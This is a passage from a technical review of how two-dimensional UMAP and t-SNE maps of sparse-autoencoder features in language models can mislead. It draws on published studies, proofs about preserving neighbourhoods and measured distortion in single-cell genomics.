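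An empty area on a map is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The model can also represent a concept by combining broader features, and the concept then has no point of its own on the map.

### A 36-feature map and its baseline

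He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, released 256 dictionaries for the language model Llama-3.1-8B and drew a neighbourhood map with a numerical baseline. They chose a middle-layer feature that is active on historical events harmful to humanity, and collected the six features most similar to it from each of two smaller dictionaries and the 24 most similar from a larger one. GPT-4o described the features from the texts on which they were most active, and all 36 were about wars, pandemics, natural disasters and similar events. On the UMAP plot, features for large-scale wars occupied one region, and those for climate change, pandemics and financial crises occupied others.

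He and colleagues warn that cosine similarity does not directly measure similarity in meaning, and that there is no principled threshold for calling two features neighbours. For comparison, they drew as many random directions as the dictionaries have features, in the same 4,096 dimensions. The highest cosine between any two random directions was 0.09 for the smaller dictionary size and 0.10 for the larger, while the least similar pair on their map had a cosine of 0.28.

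This rules out a map of random directions, but the 36 features were not a random sample. All of them are close to the same central feature, and two otherwise unrelated features that each have a cosine of about 0.53 with it would have a cosine of about 0.28 with each other. A more informative baseline would come from choosing other central features at random from the same dictionaries, collecting their neighbours in the same way, and checking how often the neighbours' descriptions share a theme.

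The smaller groupings, such as the regions for wars and pandemics, deserve more caution than the overall theme because they depend on UMAP, which can lay out so few points poorly. Some adjacent points may also be near-copies of each other from the two smaller dictionaries. He and colleagues found that features in one of these dictionaries usually had a much closer match in the other than random directions would.

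The wider dictionary contained a new feature, active only on Brexit. The closest feature in the smaller dictionaries was a general one for historical movements. He et al. take this as evidence that wider dictionaries learn new features, not only frequent combinations of old ones.

### Whether features that are active together lie together

Researchers can also group features by when they are active, without reading labels, and then check whether the features in each group have similar directions. Li, Michaud and colleagues did this in *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025), using a dictionary of about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features were active in each block. They then grouped features that tended to be active in the same blocks, without using the decoder vectors.

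Of the five measures of co-activation they tried, the phi coefficient matched the geometry best:

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{P(i,j) - P(i)\,P(j)}{\sqrt{P(i)\,(1 - P(i))\;P(j)\,(1 - P(j))}}$$

$P(i,j)$ is the share of blocks in which both features are active, and $P(i)$ and $P(j)$ are the shares in which feature $i$ and feature $j$ are active, respectively. The result is the ordinary correlation between two on-off variables.

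Suppose two features are each active in 100 of 10,000 blocks. If they share 50 of those blocks, phi is about 0.49, and if they share none, it is about −0.01. The features would agree in 99% of all blocks in the first case and 98% in the second, because rare features are both inactive most of the time.

When Li and colleagues divided the features into two groups, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other mostly on English text. When they used three, the English group split mainly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The groups occupied visibly different areas of a t-SNE plot, but they used the plot only for display and tested the relation between group and position in the original space.

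One test compared the co-activation groups with groups based on the cosine similarity of decoder vectors. Their agreement was 954 standard deviations above that obtained by randomly permuting the group labels. In another test, a simple classifier predicted a feature's co-activation group from its decoder vector. Its accuracy on unseen features was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers given random directions. Features with a higher cosine similarity also tended to have a higher phi coefficient, though the relation was weaker in the model's first layer than in layer 12.

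This is the best evidence from a trained model in these studies that direction and activity are related, because it covers a whole dictionary and doesn't depend on anyone's reading of labels. Its main limitation is its coarse scale. Two features can share a 256-token block without ever being active on the same token, and groups as broad as "code and mathematics" provide little evidence about whether the ten points around a particular feature belong together.

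The large numbers of standard deviations also don't measure how strong the relation is. A relation can be statistically certain but weak, as in Kendiukhov's study of the gene-activity model Geneformer. He found 6 to 12 groups of co-active features in each layer, many with a clear biological theme such as the cell cycle or immune signalling. Yet cosine similarities within groups were on average only 0.075 standard deviations higher than those between groups. If both sets of similarities are roughly normally distributed, a random pair from the same group is more similar than a random pair from different groups only about 52% of the time.

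A layer of Geneformer has about 4,600 features, which form more than ten million pairs. With eight groups of equal size, a difference of 0.075 would be about 80 standard errors from zero if the pairs were independent, which is not quite true. An effect too weak to see on a map can therefore be highly statistically significant. Kendiukhov's average covers every pair, not only the closest, so it does not contradict the result for Gemma.

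Li and colleagues also searched the features for finer structure in the form of parallelograms. In the classic example, the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". Their initial search found mostly noise. They got clearer parallelograms from the model's own activation vectors after removing directions unrelated to meaning, such as one that tracked word length. So there is little support for reading the direction from one feature to another on a map as a relation of meaning, even where closeness is informative.

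### Features that clustering leaves out

HDBSCAN, the density-based algorithm that many mapmakers use, can search a whole dictionary for clusters without starting from a chosen feature. In decoder vectors from GPT-2 Small, it finds some small groups with an obvious theme. One contains 17 features for compass directions, such as "northern" and "southern". Another has five features for different uses of the word "side", and a third covers days of the week and "yesterday".

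The compass features come from the model's input, where an activation vector contains information only about the current token and its position. Their closeness therefore shows that the model starts with similar vectors for these words, but not that it later uses the words in the same way. The features for "side" involve the same word with different meanings, such as a side of a building and a side in an argument.

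Most features do not belong to any such group. In dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, HDBSCAN marked more than 90% of features as noise in every layer. Even in the best layer of GPT-2 Small, about 65% were unclustered. Different settings would change these figures, and a feature that HDBSCAN marks as noise may still have meaningful neighbours. But a set of well-formed clusters chosen for display can come from a small minority of the dictionary.

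Neighbouring features look less related when one starts from the closest pairs than when one starts from an interpretable feature, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. In a Gemma-2-2B dictionary for layer 10, the pair with the highest cosine similarity, 0.92, has one label about weather and outdoor conditions and another about scientific terminology and data analysis. The next pair, at 0.90, has labels about modal verbs and Java interfaces. In layer 20, however, one of the closest pairs consists of two features for the word "the". The mismatched labels may be wrong, or the most extreme pairs may be unusual features that are rarely active.

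Related features can also be far apart. In Gemma-2-2B, 20 pairs of concepts with opposite meanings had an average cosine similarity close to that of random pairs. A map of decoder vectors may therefore not place features for happiness and sadness near each other, even though the two topics are closely related.

Gorton's maps of the image-recognition network InceptionV1 show a similar problem with visual features. Earlier researchers had studied the detectors in the network's early layers individually and sorted them into families, such as curves and lines. When Gorton mapped an ordinary dictionary, she found structure within some families, including the curve detectors, but no obvious separation between families. When she used the group crosscoder, whose similarity measure allows for rotations and reflections, the clusters largely matched the known families. Some clusters were also ordered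 internally, such as the one for divots and corners, which ran from angular to curved shapes.

A plausible reason is that ordinary cosine similarity can separate detectors for the same shape at different angles. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two maps used different dictionaries as well as different similarity measures. Gorton also judged the separation by eye, with the known families as a guide. Measuring how often a feature's nearest neighbours belong to its own family would have made the two methods easier to compare.

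### Comparing two models by their maps

*Beyond Accuracy* uses feature maps to compare two versions of a classifier that detects suicidal ideation in Reddit posts. One version was trained on an existing dataset, and the other on a mixture of real posts and synthetic ones that ChatGPT wrote to cover under-represented topics such as immigration and family problems. For each version, the researchers trained a dictionary of 4,096 features and projected the decoder vectors with UMAP. They then assigned each feature to the topic where its average activation was highest and highlighted one topic at a time.

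The model trained only on the original data had a few scattered features for immigration and perfectionism. The model trained with the added data had more of these features, often in compact regions. The study concludes that the added data made the model's representation of the topics clearer and more specialised.

The maps alone only weakly support this. Every feature gets a topic, even if it responds almost equally to all of them, so a highlighted point may not be a specialised feature. More highlighted points also tend to look denser. And since each map has its own dictionary and UMAP run, a group that looks tighter on one map than on the other may not have more similar decoder vectors. Comparing the average cosine similarity between decoder vectors within each topic would test this directly.

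The study does provide a numerical comparison, but of activations rather than decoder vectors. It measures the cosine distance between the average feature activations for posts on a topic and those for unrelated Reddit posts. The distance rose for 11 of the 13 topics in its table:

| Topic | Original data | With synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship problems | 0.178 | 0.513 |
| Family issues | 0.199 | 0.466 |
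| Immigration | 0.015 | 0.199 |
| Hopelessness | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| Unemployment | 0.903 | 0.824 |

The posts on each topic were synthetic, however, while the unrelated posts came from real Reddit users. A model trained on synthetic posts might have learned to recognise generated text, which would increase the distance even if the model understood family problems or immigration no better. Using real posts for both would rule out this explanation.

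*Beyond Accuracy* acknowledges that UMAP patterns depend on the settings and that separation between topics does not show that the topics affect the classifier's decisions. It leaves interventions on the features to future work. These limits matter especially in mental-health care, where someone might use a tidy cluster as a reason to trust a model.

### Maps that arrange features by their descriptions

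Some newer maps arrange features without using their decoder vectors. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents an interactive map of 36,864 features from the small language model SmolLM2. GPT-5-mini wrote a short explanation of each feature from the 16 passages that activated it most. Another model turned the explanations into vectors, and a hierarchical version of UMAP arranged those vectors at several levels of detail. Users can select a broad group to see the features within it.

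This is a sensible way to search a large dictionary. For example, Marcílio-Jr and Eler used it to find a rare feature for dashes and list markers within a larger group of punctuation features. But closeness on a map laid out from labels, like this one, does not show whether features have similar directions. The coloured categories are not an independent check either, because the analysts assigned them by hand.

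A map of explanations can also contain clusters that the labelling process created. The instructions to GPT-5-mini marked each activating token with double angle brackets, and several of the resulting explanations mention those brackets as if they were part of the text. One describes tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", and another describes emojis and arrows placed inside the brackets to mark categories. Marcílio-Jr and Eler report a subcluster for placeholder markers and give the empty pair of brackets as an example. GPT-5-mini probably mistook the highlighting for content, although some of the original passages may have contained such brackets. If it made that mistake, part of that cluster reflects the wording of the instructions rather than anything in SmolLM2.

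## Proofs about fitting neighbourhoods into two dimensions

A two-dimensional map may put the wrong features next to each other, or it may put the right ones together without showing how similar their directions are. Mathematicians have proved results about both problems, mostly for t-SNE, and have also found conditions under which clusters are certain to appear.

### Why a plane runs out of room

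In a model with 2,000 dimensions, one feature's decoder vector can easily have a cosine of 0.3 with those of 1,000 other features that otherwise have nothing in common. Any two of the 1,000 then have a cosine of about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with each other, so the central feature is the nearest neighbour of each of them.

A flat map cannot place all 1,000 features less than some distance $r$ from the central one and at least $r$ from each other. At most five points can satisfy both conditions, because any two of them must be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre.

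Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, study this problem for data of any kind. They describe the data as a graph, with a point for each item and a link between each pair of neighbours. The arrangement above is a star graph, in which one hub has links to all the other points and there are no further links. A layout with positions $y_i$ preserves a graph if there is some distance $r$ for which

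$$\lVert y_i - y_j \rVert < r \ \text{ for neighbours}, \qquad \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert \geq \alpha r \ \text{ for non-neighbours}$$

If $\alpha = 1$, a circle of radius $r$ around a point contains all of its neighbours and no other points. With a smaller $\alpha$, non-neighbours can also lie inside the circle. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a non-neighbour may be only half as far away as the most distant neighbour.

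Allowing the outer points of a star graph to be closer together does not help much. If they are at least $\alpha r$ apart, discs of radius $\alpha r/2$ around them do not overlap, and all fit inside a disc of radius $r(1 + \alpha/2)$ around the centre. Comparing areas gives a limit of $(1 + 2/\alpha)^2$ outer points, which is 25 for $\alpha = 0.5$. In $D$ dimensions the exponent is $D$, so the limit grows exponentially with the dimension, and the dimension needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points. A star of 16,384 points needs at least nine dimensions for $\alpha = 1$ and at least seven for $\alpha = 0.5$.

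### What "almost all graphs" covers

Snoeck and colleagues prove that this kind of crowding is the rule among graphs. For $n \geq 82$ points, all but a fraction $2^{-n/5}$ of the possible graphs need a dimension of at least

$$\frac{\log n - 2\log 2}{2\log(8/\alpha)}$$

In a typical graph, any two points are either neighbours or share a neighbour, so a layout has to keep all the points in a small region. But no large group of points are all neighbours of one another, so many points also have to stay apart. A dimension of about $\log_2 n$ is always enough if the layout can use any kind of space, including curved ones.

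To compare such different spaces, the theorem measures dimension by how many balls of half the radius it takes to cover a ball. The plane has dimension 3 by this measure. For 16,384 points and $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula gives a minimum dimension of only 1.5, so it does not rule out a flat map at that value of $\alpha$. A separate theorem for ordinary Euclidean space is much stricter, but it applies only when $\alpha = 1$. In that case, almost all graphs with $n$ points need at least $n/15 - 1/4$ dimensions, or about 1,092 for 16,384 points.

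A typical graph is a poor model of a dictionary, however. Choosing a graph at random amounts to tossing a coin for every pair, which would give each of 16,384 features about 8,192 neighbours, while a UMAP neighbour list might have 15. In real data, two neighbours of the same point also tend to be fairly close to each other, which coin tosses don't reproduce. Some highly structured graphs fit easily into a plane, including chains, rings and groups in which every point is a neighbour of every other, so a ring of features for the days of the week would fit.

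Snoeck and colleagues also consider random graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. Almost all of these need a dimension on the order of $\log n / \log\log n$, which is only slightly less demanding for large $n$. But with 16 neighbours per point and 16,384 points, the explicit lower bound on the dimension is only about 1.7, even for $\alpha = 1$. They leave open what happens for data on smooth curved surfaces, and what share of the neighbourhoods a two-dimensional layout could preserve. Their definition counts a single misplaced pair as a failure, so the theorems do not show how many neighbours are wrong in a real feature map.

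They do have a result for clustered data. In their model, two points in the same cluster are neighbours with probability $p$, and two points in different clusters are neighbours with a lower probability $q$. For $k$ clusters of equal size, the dimension needed is, with high probability, at least

$$\frac{(1 - \xi)\log n + \xi \log(k/2)}{\log(8/\alpha)}, \qquad \xi = p - q + pq$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, $\xi$ is 0.89, so the number of clusters matters more than the number of points. The $\log n$ term disappears only when $p = 1$, meaning all points in a cluster are neighbours. It returns even then if the layout must leave a clear gap between neighbours and non-neighbours ($\alpha > 1$).

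If every pair of points within a cluster were linked and there were no links between clusters, a layout could put each cluster on its own spot along a line. Clustered data are hard to lay out because of missing links within clusters and stray links between them. A map can therefore show the clusters correctly and still get many individual neighbours wrong.

A two-dimensional map also puts points right beside features that have no similar feature anywhere in the dictionary. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) consider random directions, which in high dimensions are all far apart. They prove that any layout inside a disc puts almost every point very close to another point that was originally far from it, because the disc has too little room to keep them all apart. If 16,384 points share a disc of radius $B$, each one's share of the area is a disc of radius $B/128$.

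### The same plot from strong and weak clusters

A layout that placed every neighbour correctly would still not show how close those neighbours are. Bergam and colleagues prove this for t-SNE using the silhouette score, a common measure of cluster strength. Each point's score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. An average score near 1 means the clusters are tight and well separated, and an average near 0 means they are barely separated.

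Their theorem states that for any data set with a positive score and any fraction $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is another data set with $\varepsilon$ times that score and exactly the same possible t-SNE results, whatever the perplexity. So even a plot with a perfect score of 1 could come from data with a score just above 0.

The second data set, which they call an impostor, is made by shrinking all the squared distances by the same factor and then adding the same constant to each. The added constant has no effect on t-SNE, as explained earlier, and a smaller $\sigma_i$ compensates for the shrinking. The points end up almost equally far apart, but the order of their distances stays the same. Points with these new distances always exist, though they may need up to $n - 1$ dimensions.

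Bergam and colleagues built an impostor for a set of gene-activity measurements from 2,638 single cells, each described by 50 numbers. The t-SNE plots of the real and impostor data were hard to tell apart, although the clusters in the impostor data were far weaker. Every cell also had the same nearest neighbour in both data sets, the same second-nearest neighbour, and so on. Either plot would work equally well for finding similar cells, but could badly mislead someone trying to judge whether the cells form distinct types.

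### Scaling the cosines in a dictionary

The same argument applies to decoder vectors. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is $s = 2 - 2c$, where $c$ is the cosine. If a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 multiplies every cosine between two different features, the new squared distance is

$$s' = 2 - 2\lambda c = \lambda s + 2(1 - \lambda)$$

This is the impostor construction again: shrink by $\lambda$, then add a constant. If t-SNE replaces each $\sigma_i^2$ with $\lambda\sigma_i^2$, then

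$$\exp\left(-\frac{s'}{2\lambda\sigma_i^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{s}{2\sigma_i^2}\right) \exp\left(-\frac{1 - \lambda}{\lambda\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

The last factor is the same for all of feature $i$'s neighbours, so it cancels when t-SNE divides by the total. The affinities and their perplexity are therefore unchanged, so the algorithm sets $\sigma_i$ to these new values. It then produces the same map if it starts from the same positions.

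For $\lambda = 0.1$, the map cannot distinguish these two dictionaries:

| | Cosine within clusters | Cosine between clusters | Squared distances | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong clusters | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 and 1.8 | 0.67 |
| Weak clusters | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.82 and 1.98 | 0.04 |

Two features from the same cluster point in nearly the same direction in the first dictionary and are almost perpendicular in the second.

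UMAP with cosine distance has the same blind spot when it builds its neighbour graph. The earlier comparison of two features with identical edge weights was an example, because the second feature's cosines were all a fifth of the first's. In general, $d = 1 - c$ becomes $d' = \lambda d + (1 - \lambda)$, so $d' - \rho' = \lambda(d - \rho)$, and replacing $\sigma$ with $\lambda\sigma$ restores the original edge weights:

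$$\exp\left(-\frac{d' - \rho'}{\lambda\sigma}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{d - \rho}{\sigma}\right)$$

These weights still sum to $\log_2 k$, so UMAP chooses $\lambda\sigma$. It lays out the points from the graph alone, so the same graph, starting positions and random choices give the same map.

This seems to conflict with a test by Bergam and colleagues, who ran UMAP on the single-cell data and on the impostor and found similar clusters in different positions. They concluded that UMAP lacks t-SNE's exact invariance. The choice of distance probably explains the discrepancy. Their impostor adds a constant to squared straight-line distances, but UMAP normally uses unsquared ones, and taking square roots stops the constant from cancelling.

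The effect on the weights can be small. Suppose $k = 3$ and a feature has neighbours at cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With straight-line distance, the edge weights are about 1, 0.38 and 0.21. Multiplying the cosines by 0.1 changes the weights to about 1, 0.41 and 0.17. With cosine distance, they are about 1, 0.41 and 0.17 both before and after the multiplication. UMAP's random sampling could also have moved the clusters.

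Running principal component analysis (PCA) before t-SNE, as is common, also breaks the exact invariance. PCA keeps only the directions in which the data vary most, so it discards part of the added constant. In tests on 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues could still get similar plots from data with very different cluster strengths.

The number of dimensions in the model is a more serious limit on the argument. If $G$ is the table of cosines between all pairs of features, the rescaled table is $\lambda G + (1 - \lambda)I$, where $I$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All eigenvalues of this table are at least $1 - \lambda$, so vectors with the new cosines exist, but they are linearly independent, and $n$ features therefore need $n$ dimensions. A model with 2,000 dimensions could not contain an exactly rescaled dictionary of 16,384 features, so exact rescaling is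 possible only for smaller maps, such as a plot of a few dozen features around a chosen one.

An approximately rescaled dictionary could still fit. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the cosines within clusters would fall from 0.9 to 0.09, no higher than those between nearest neighbours among random directions, so the clusters would probably be indistinguishable from chance overlaps. But with $\lambda = 0.4$, the cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 would become 0.36 and 0.04, and the clusters would still stand out. So clear islands on a map of a large dictionary are some evidence that the cosines within them are above the chance level, but they cannot show whether the features in them are nearly parallel or closer to perpendicular.

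### Nearly equidistant points

The impostor construction also works in reverse. Adding a large constant to all the squared distances does not change a t-SNE plot, so very small differences on top of that constant can determine the whole plot. Bergam and colleagues prove that if t-SNE can produce a plot from some dataset, it can produce the same plot from points whose distances are as close to equal as one likes. In one demonstration, they started with 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. Different changes led to very different t-SNE plots, and UMAP was similarly unstable on the same data.

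For nearly perpendicular vectors of length one, a 1% change in squared distance corresponds to a cosine of 0.01 instead of 0. Random directions in 2,000 dimensions typically have cosines about twice as large. However, the researchers chose their changes to form a pattern, which the cosines between random directions lack. The result therefore shows that cosines this small can produce structure on a map, but not that they usually do.

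Li and Mossel show that when more than three points are all exactly the same distance apart, the best t-SNE layout puts them all on the same spot. The affinities between all pairs are equal, so the layout should make all distances on the page equal too, and a plane has room for only three points at equal, non-zero distances. They also prove that for random directions, the optimum puts nearly all the points in a very small disc. That proof keeps $\sigma$ fixed, but the usual software adjusts it until even small differences between distances count. The software also rarely finds the global optimum.

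### Added points and outliers

One extra point can hide clusters that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE separated the clusters clearly, but when they added a point at the average position of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the plot. In high dimensions, two random points from the same cloud are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from its centre, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. Much of the affinity that had held the clusters together shifted to the added point. The same happened with 5,000 points.

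Something similar could happen on a feature map if a researcher forgets to scale the decoder vectors to length one. Perpendicular vectors of length one are 1.41 apart, but a vector of nearly zero length is only about 1 away from each of them. It would be the nearest neighbour of every feature that has no cosine above 0.5 with any other feature. Scaling prevents this, but it doesn't remove the hub in the first example, whose direction overlaps with those of 1,000 otherwise unrelated features.

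A single added point affected UMAP less, although several could considerably change the shapes of its clusters. The number of points needed to change a plot also depends on the data. Bergam and colleagues added 220 points to a dataset of 2,225 BBC news articles. Each point mixed the average of a large group of articles with ten random articles. In t-SNE plots, these additions halved the silhouette score for the five news topics.

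Distant outliers have the opposite problem, because the map hides them. t-SNE gives even an isolated point a fixed minimum of affinity, which pulls it towards the others. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large t-SNE plot, the gap between one point and the rest is at most about 3.27 times the width of the rest (or 3.27 units, if that width is less than one unit). In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart. UMAP also hid outliers, and tended to place them inside clusters rather than at the edges.

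Decoder vectors of equal length cannot be extreme outliers, since no two vectors of length one are more than 2 apart. But a feature that is nearly perpendicular to all the others is still isolated in direction, and a reader who saw it at the edge of an island on the map could not tell that it was.

### Guarantees for well-separated clusters

Several earlier theorems are more favourable to t-SNE. Shaham and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding separates well-separated clusters* that the best layout under SNE, t-SNE's predecessor, keeps well-separated clusters apart. The result is informative only when clusters far outnumber the points in each cluster, which is unusual.

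Later proofs concern early exaggeration, the first few hundred steps of t-SNE. During these steps, the software multiplies all affinities by a constant, often 12, to pull neighbours together more strongly. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, assume that any two points in the same cluster of $m$ points have an affinity of at least $1/(10nm)$. With suitable settings, each cluster shrinks exponentially fast on the page until it reaches a size that depends on its affinity to points outside it. The standard settings are suitable for up to about 20,000 points.

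They argue that if the plot then shows $k$ clusters, the data will generally contain $k$ clusters too. This is consistent with the impostor result because their assumption is about affinities, and an impostor has the same affinities as the original, so it counts as equally clustered. The plot can therefore show the right number of clusters without showing how distinct they are.

Their proof did not rule out that two clusters shrink onto the same spot. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed this gap for data that meet two conditions for some number $\gamma > 0$. In the simplest case, where all clusters have the same typical squared distance $b$, these are:

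- **Within a cluster:** all squared distances are at least $b/(1 + \gamma)$, and each point is within a squared distance of $b$ of at least 51% of its cluster.
- **Between clusters:** all squared distances are at least $(1 + \gamma \log n)\, b$.

The proof also requires that no cluster be much smaller than average. Under these conditions, early exaggeration produces, with high probability, a plot in which every point is at least twice as far from any point in another cluster as from any point in its own.

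Suppose a dictionary of 16,384 features has typical cosines of 0.9 within clusters and none above 0.1 between them. The largest $\gamma$ that satisfies the second condition is about 0.82, and with that value the first condition requires every cosine within a cluster to be at most about 0.945. Near-copies of a feature, which are common on maps that combine several dictionaries, would violate the first condition. The weak dictionary from the table, with cosines of 0.09 and 0.01, can also meet both conditions if no cosine within a cluster exceeds about 0.098. The guarantee therefore covers even barely distinct clusters if they are very uniform.

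The theorem is also hard to apply to maps of ordinary size. The exaggeration factor has to be much larger than $k^2\sqrt{n}\log n$ for $k$ clusters, but much smaller than $n$. With 16,384 features, this range is empty for four or more clusters, and the usual factor of 12 is far below the lower limit for any number of clusters. The proof helps to explain why t-SNE finds clusters so well, but it does not guarantee the accuracy of a feature map with dozens of clusters.

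Real data often fail the conditions too. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked both sets of assumptions on several real and synthetic data sets and found violations in every one. None of the data sets consisted of decoder vectors. In a standard set of handwritten digits, 48% of the pairs within clusters had a lower affinity than Linderman and Steinerberger require. Violations often occur because clusters can be long or curved, so points at opposite ends are not neighbours.

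If data violate the assumption, the theorem does not apply, but the plot may still be right. Linderman and Steinerberger showed t-SNE finding clusters in handwritten digits, and those data violate their assumption too. But Yang and colleagues found five data sets with clear groups of neighbours that t-SNE failed to show as clusters. Better optimisation did not help with the three they examined further. Another method showed the clusters clearly, even though its layouts scored worse on t-SNE's objective. The lack of a cluster on a map is therefore weak evidence that a group of features doesn't exist.

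### What survives of the neighbour order

These methods are useful partly because they ignore the overall level of the distances. De Bodt and colleagues explain that distances in high-dimensional data tend to all be similar, and that methods that try to reproduce them in two dimensions often produce shapeless plots. Ignoring the overall level can also filter out noise, because independent noise in thousands of dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance.

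Multiplying all cosines by the same positive number doesn't change their order either, so each feature keeps the same list of nearest neighbours. But a two-dimensional layout may not have room to show that order.

Li and Mossel give an example where a t-SNE plot can separate clusters correctly but still misrepresent which points are neighbours. They take random points on a high-dimensional sphere and remove a thin band around the equator, which leaves two caps. The theorem by Arora and colleagues suggests that t-SNE should separate the caps, and numerical experiments mostly support this. Yet within each cap, almost every point is very close in the plot to some point that was far from it on the sphere.

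## Measured distortion and how people read the plots

Proofs show that a flat map must lose some neighbours, but not how many it loses in practice. Researchers measure this by comparing each point's neighbours in the original space with its neighbours on the map. Most of these measurements come from biology, where t-SNE and UMAP plots are very common and researchers disagree about their value.

### Counting lost and false neighbours

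Neighbour recall is the share of a point's $k$ nearest neighbours in the original space that are still among its $k$ nearest on the map. Suppose $k = 5$ and a feature's nearest neighbours in the original space are A, B, C, D and E. If its five nearest on the map are A, C, F, G and H, two of the original five remain and the recall is 0.4. The recall of a whole map is the average over its points.

Recall treats all false neighbours alike. F, G and H might really be the feature's 6th, 7th and 9th nearest neighbours, or they might be its 6th, 900th and 12,000th. Trustworthiness separates these cases by penalising each false neighbour according to its true rank:

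$$T = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in F_i} (r_{ij} - k)$$

Here $F_i$ is the set of false neighbours of point $i$, and $r_{ij}$ is the rank of $j$ among the neighbours of $i$ in the original space. The fraction in front scales the total so that the worst possible map scores 0.

The worst possible penalty for a single feature in a dictionary of 16,384 is 81,880. The first set of ranks gives a penalty of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and a score of 0.9999. The second gives a penalty of 1 + 895 + 11,995 = 12,891 and a score of 0.84.

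A map of a large dictionary can easily have high trustworthiness. If all five of a feature's nearest neighbours on the page were false and each ranked about 800th in the original space, recall would be 0 but trustworthiness would still be about 0.95. Placing the points at random would give a trustworthiness of about 0.5 and a recall of about 0.0003. Recall is therefore the more useful measure for someone who wants to find a feature's closest neighbours on a map.

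### The dispute in single-cell genomics

Single-cell experiments measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Biologists often plot the cells with t-SNE or UMAP and interpret separate clusters of points as cell types. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that these plots are too distorted even for exploring data.

Their datasets included neurons from the mouse brain, mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus, and cultured stem cells. Following common practice, they first reduced the data with PCA, for example to 50 dimensions, and then used t-SNE or UMAP to reduce it to two. They used the Jaccard distance to compare each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after reduction. This distance is the share of cells in the two lists combined that appear in only one of them. The average distance was consistently above 0.7 relative to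 the original gene data, and above 0.8 relative to the PCA data.

A Jaccard distance of 0.8 between two neighbour lists of equal length corresponds to a recall of 33%, not 20%. For example, two lists of 30 cells that share 10 contain 50 different cells, 40 of which are on only one list. The reported averages imply an average recall below 46% relative to the gene data and below 33% relative to the PCA data. The overlap was generally worse in larger datasets, and leaving out the PCA step often made it even worse.

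Larger patterns were also unreliable. Chari and Pachter ranked cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings from the plot had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those from the gene data. They also found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells in which all the cells were about equally far apart. Some groups were tight and others loose, but they looked equally spread out on the UMAP plot.

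In one example, they merged two datasets of pancreatic cells using two methods. Both methods mixed the cells to a similar degree in the merged gene data, but the UMAP plots showed good mixing for one method and clear separation for the other. Similarly, a reader who judges whether two dictionaries have learned the same features by how well their points mix on a combined map could get the wrong answer.

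In their best-known demonstration, Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while keeping the distances between cells as accurate as possible. They then measured how well the elephant and the t-SNE and UMAP plots preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within them. The elephant did about as well as the other plots, which they took as evidence that the shapes on such plots are arbitrary.

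Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but disagreed with the conclusion. Both measures are about distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. On the same three datasets, they measured recall with $k = 10$ and the share of a cell's page neighbours that belong to its own type:

| | t-SNE and UMAP | Two-dimensional PCA and the elephant |
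|---|---|---|
| True neighbours kept | 15–40% | below 5% |
| Page neighbours of the same cell type | above 90% | below 62% |

t-SNE and UMAP lose most of each cell's exact neighbours but usually replace them with cells of the same type. Earlier studies had assigned the cell types by clustering the data, which might have favoured methods that show clusters. To check this, Lause and colleagues simulated a dataset with known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

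They also found that the types were much more clearly separated on the map than in the gene data, according to the silhouette score. They think distances in the original space are so noisy that preserving them may be undesirable. But a map that makes groups look more distinct than they are would also score higher, so the higher score is not clearly evidence of a better map.

The two sides hardly disagree about recall, since an average below 46% for 30 neighbours is consistent with 15–40% for 10. They also agree that analysts should not run further calculations on the two-dimensional positions. They disagree about whether analysts can still get good hypotheses from a plot with these faults. Chari and Pachter argue that users cannot know which patterns are distortions without already knowing the data. Lause and colleagues accept the distortions and recommend checking any pattern in the original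 data.

de Bodt and colleagues side with the defenders in their review, which shares an author with the reply (Kobak). They report that such plots led them to clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, and that plots can expose duplicated samples and wrong labels. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploration but warns that people who don't understand how it works can easily misread it. I.e. even some critics object more to publishing the plots than to using them. The defence does depend on someone actually doing the follow-up check, which a published figure can't guarantee.

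### Which findings apply to decoder vectors

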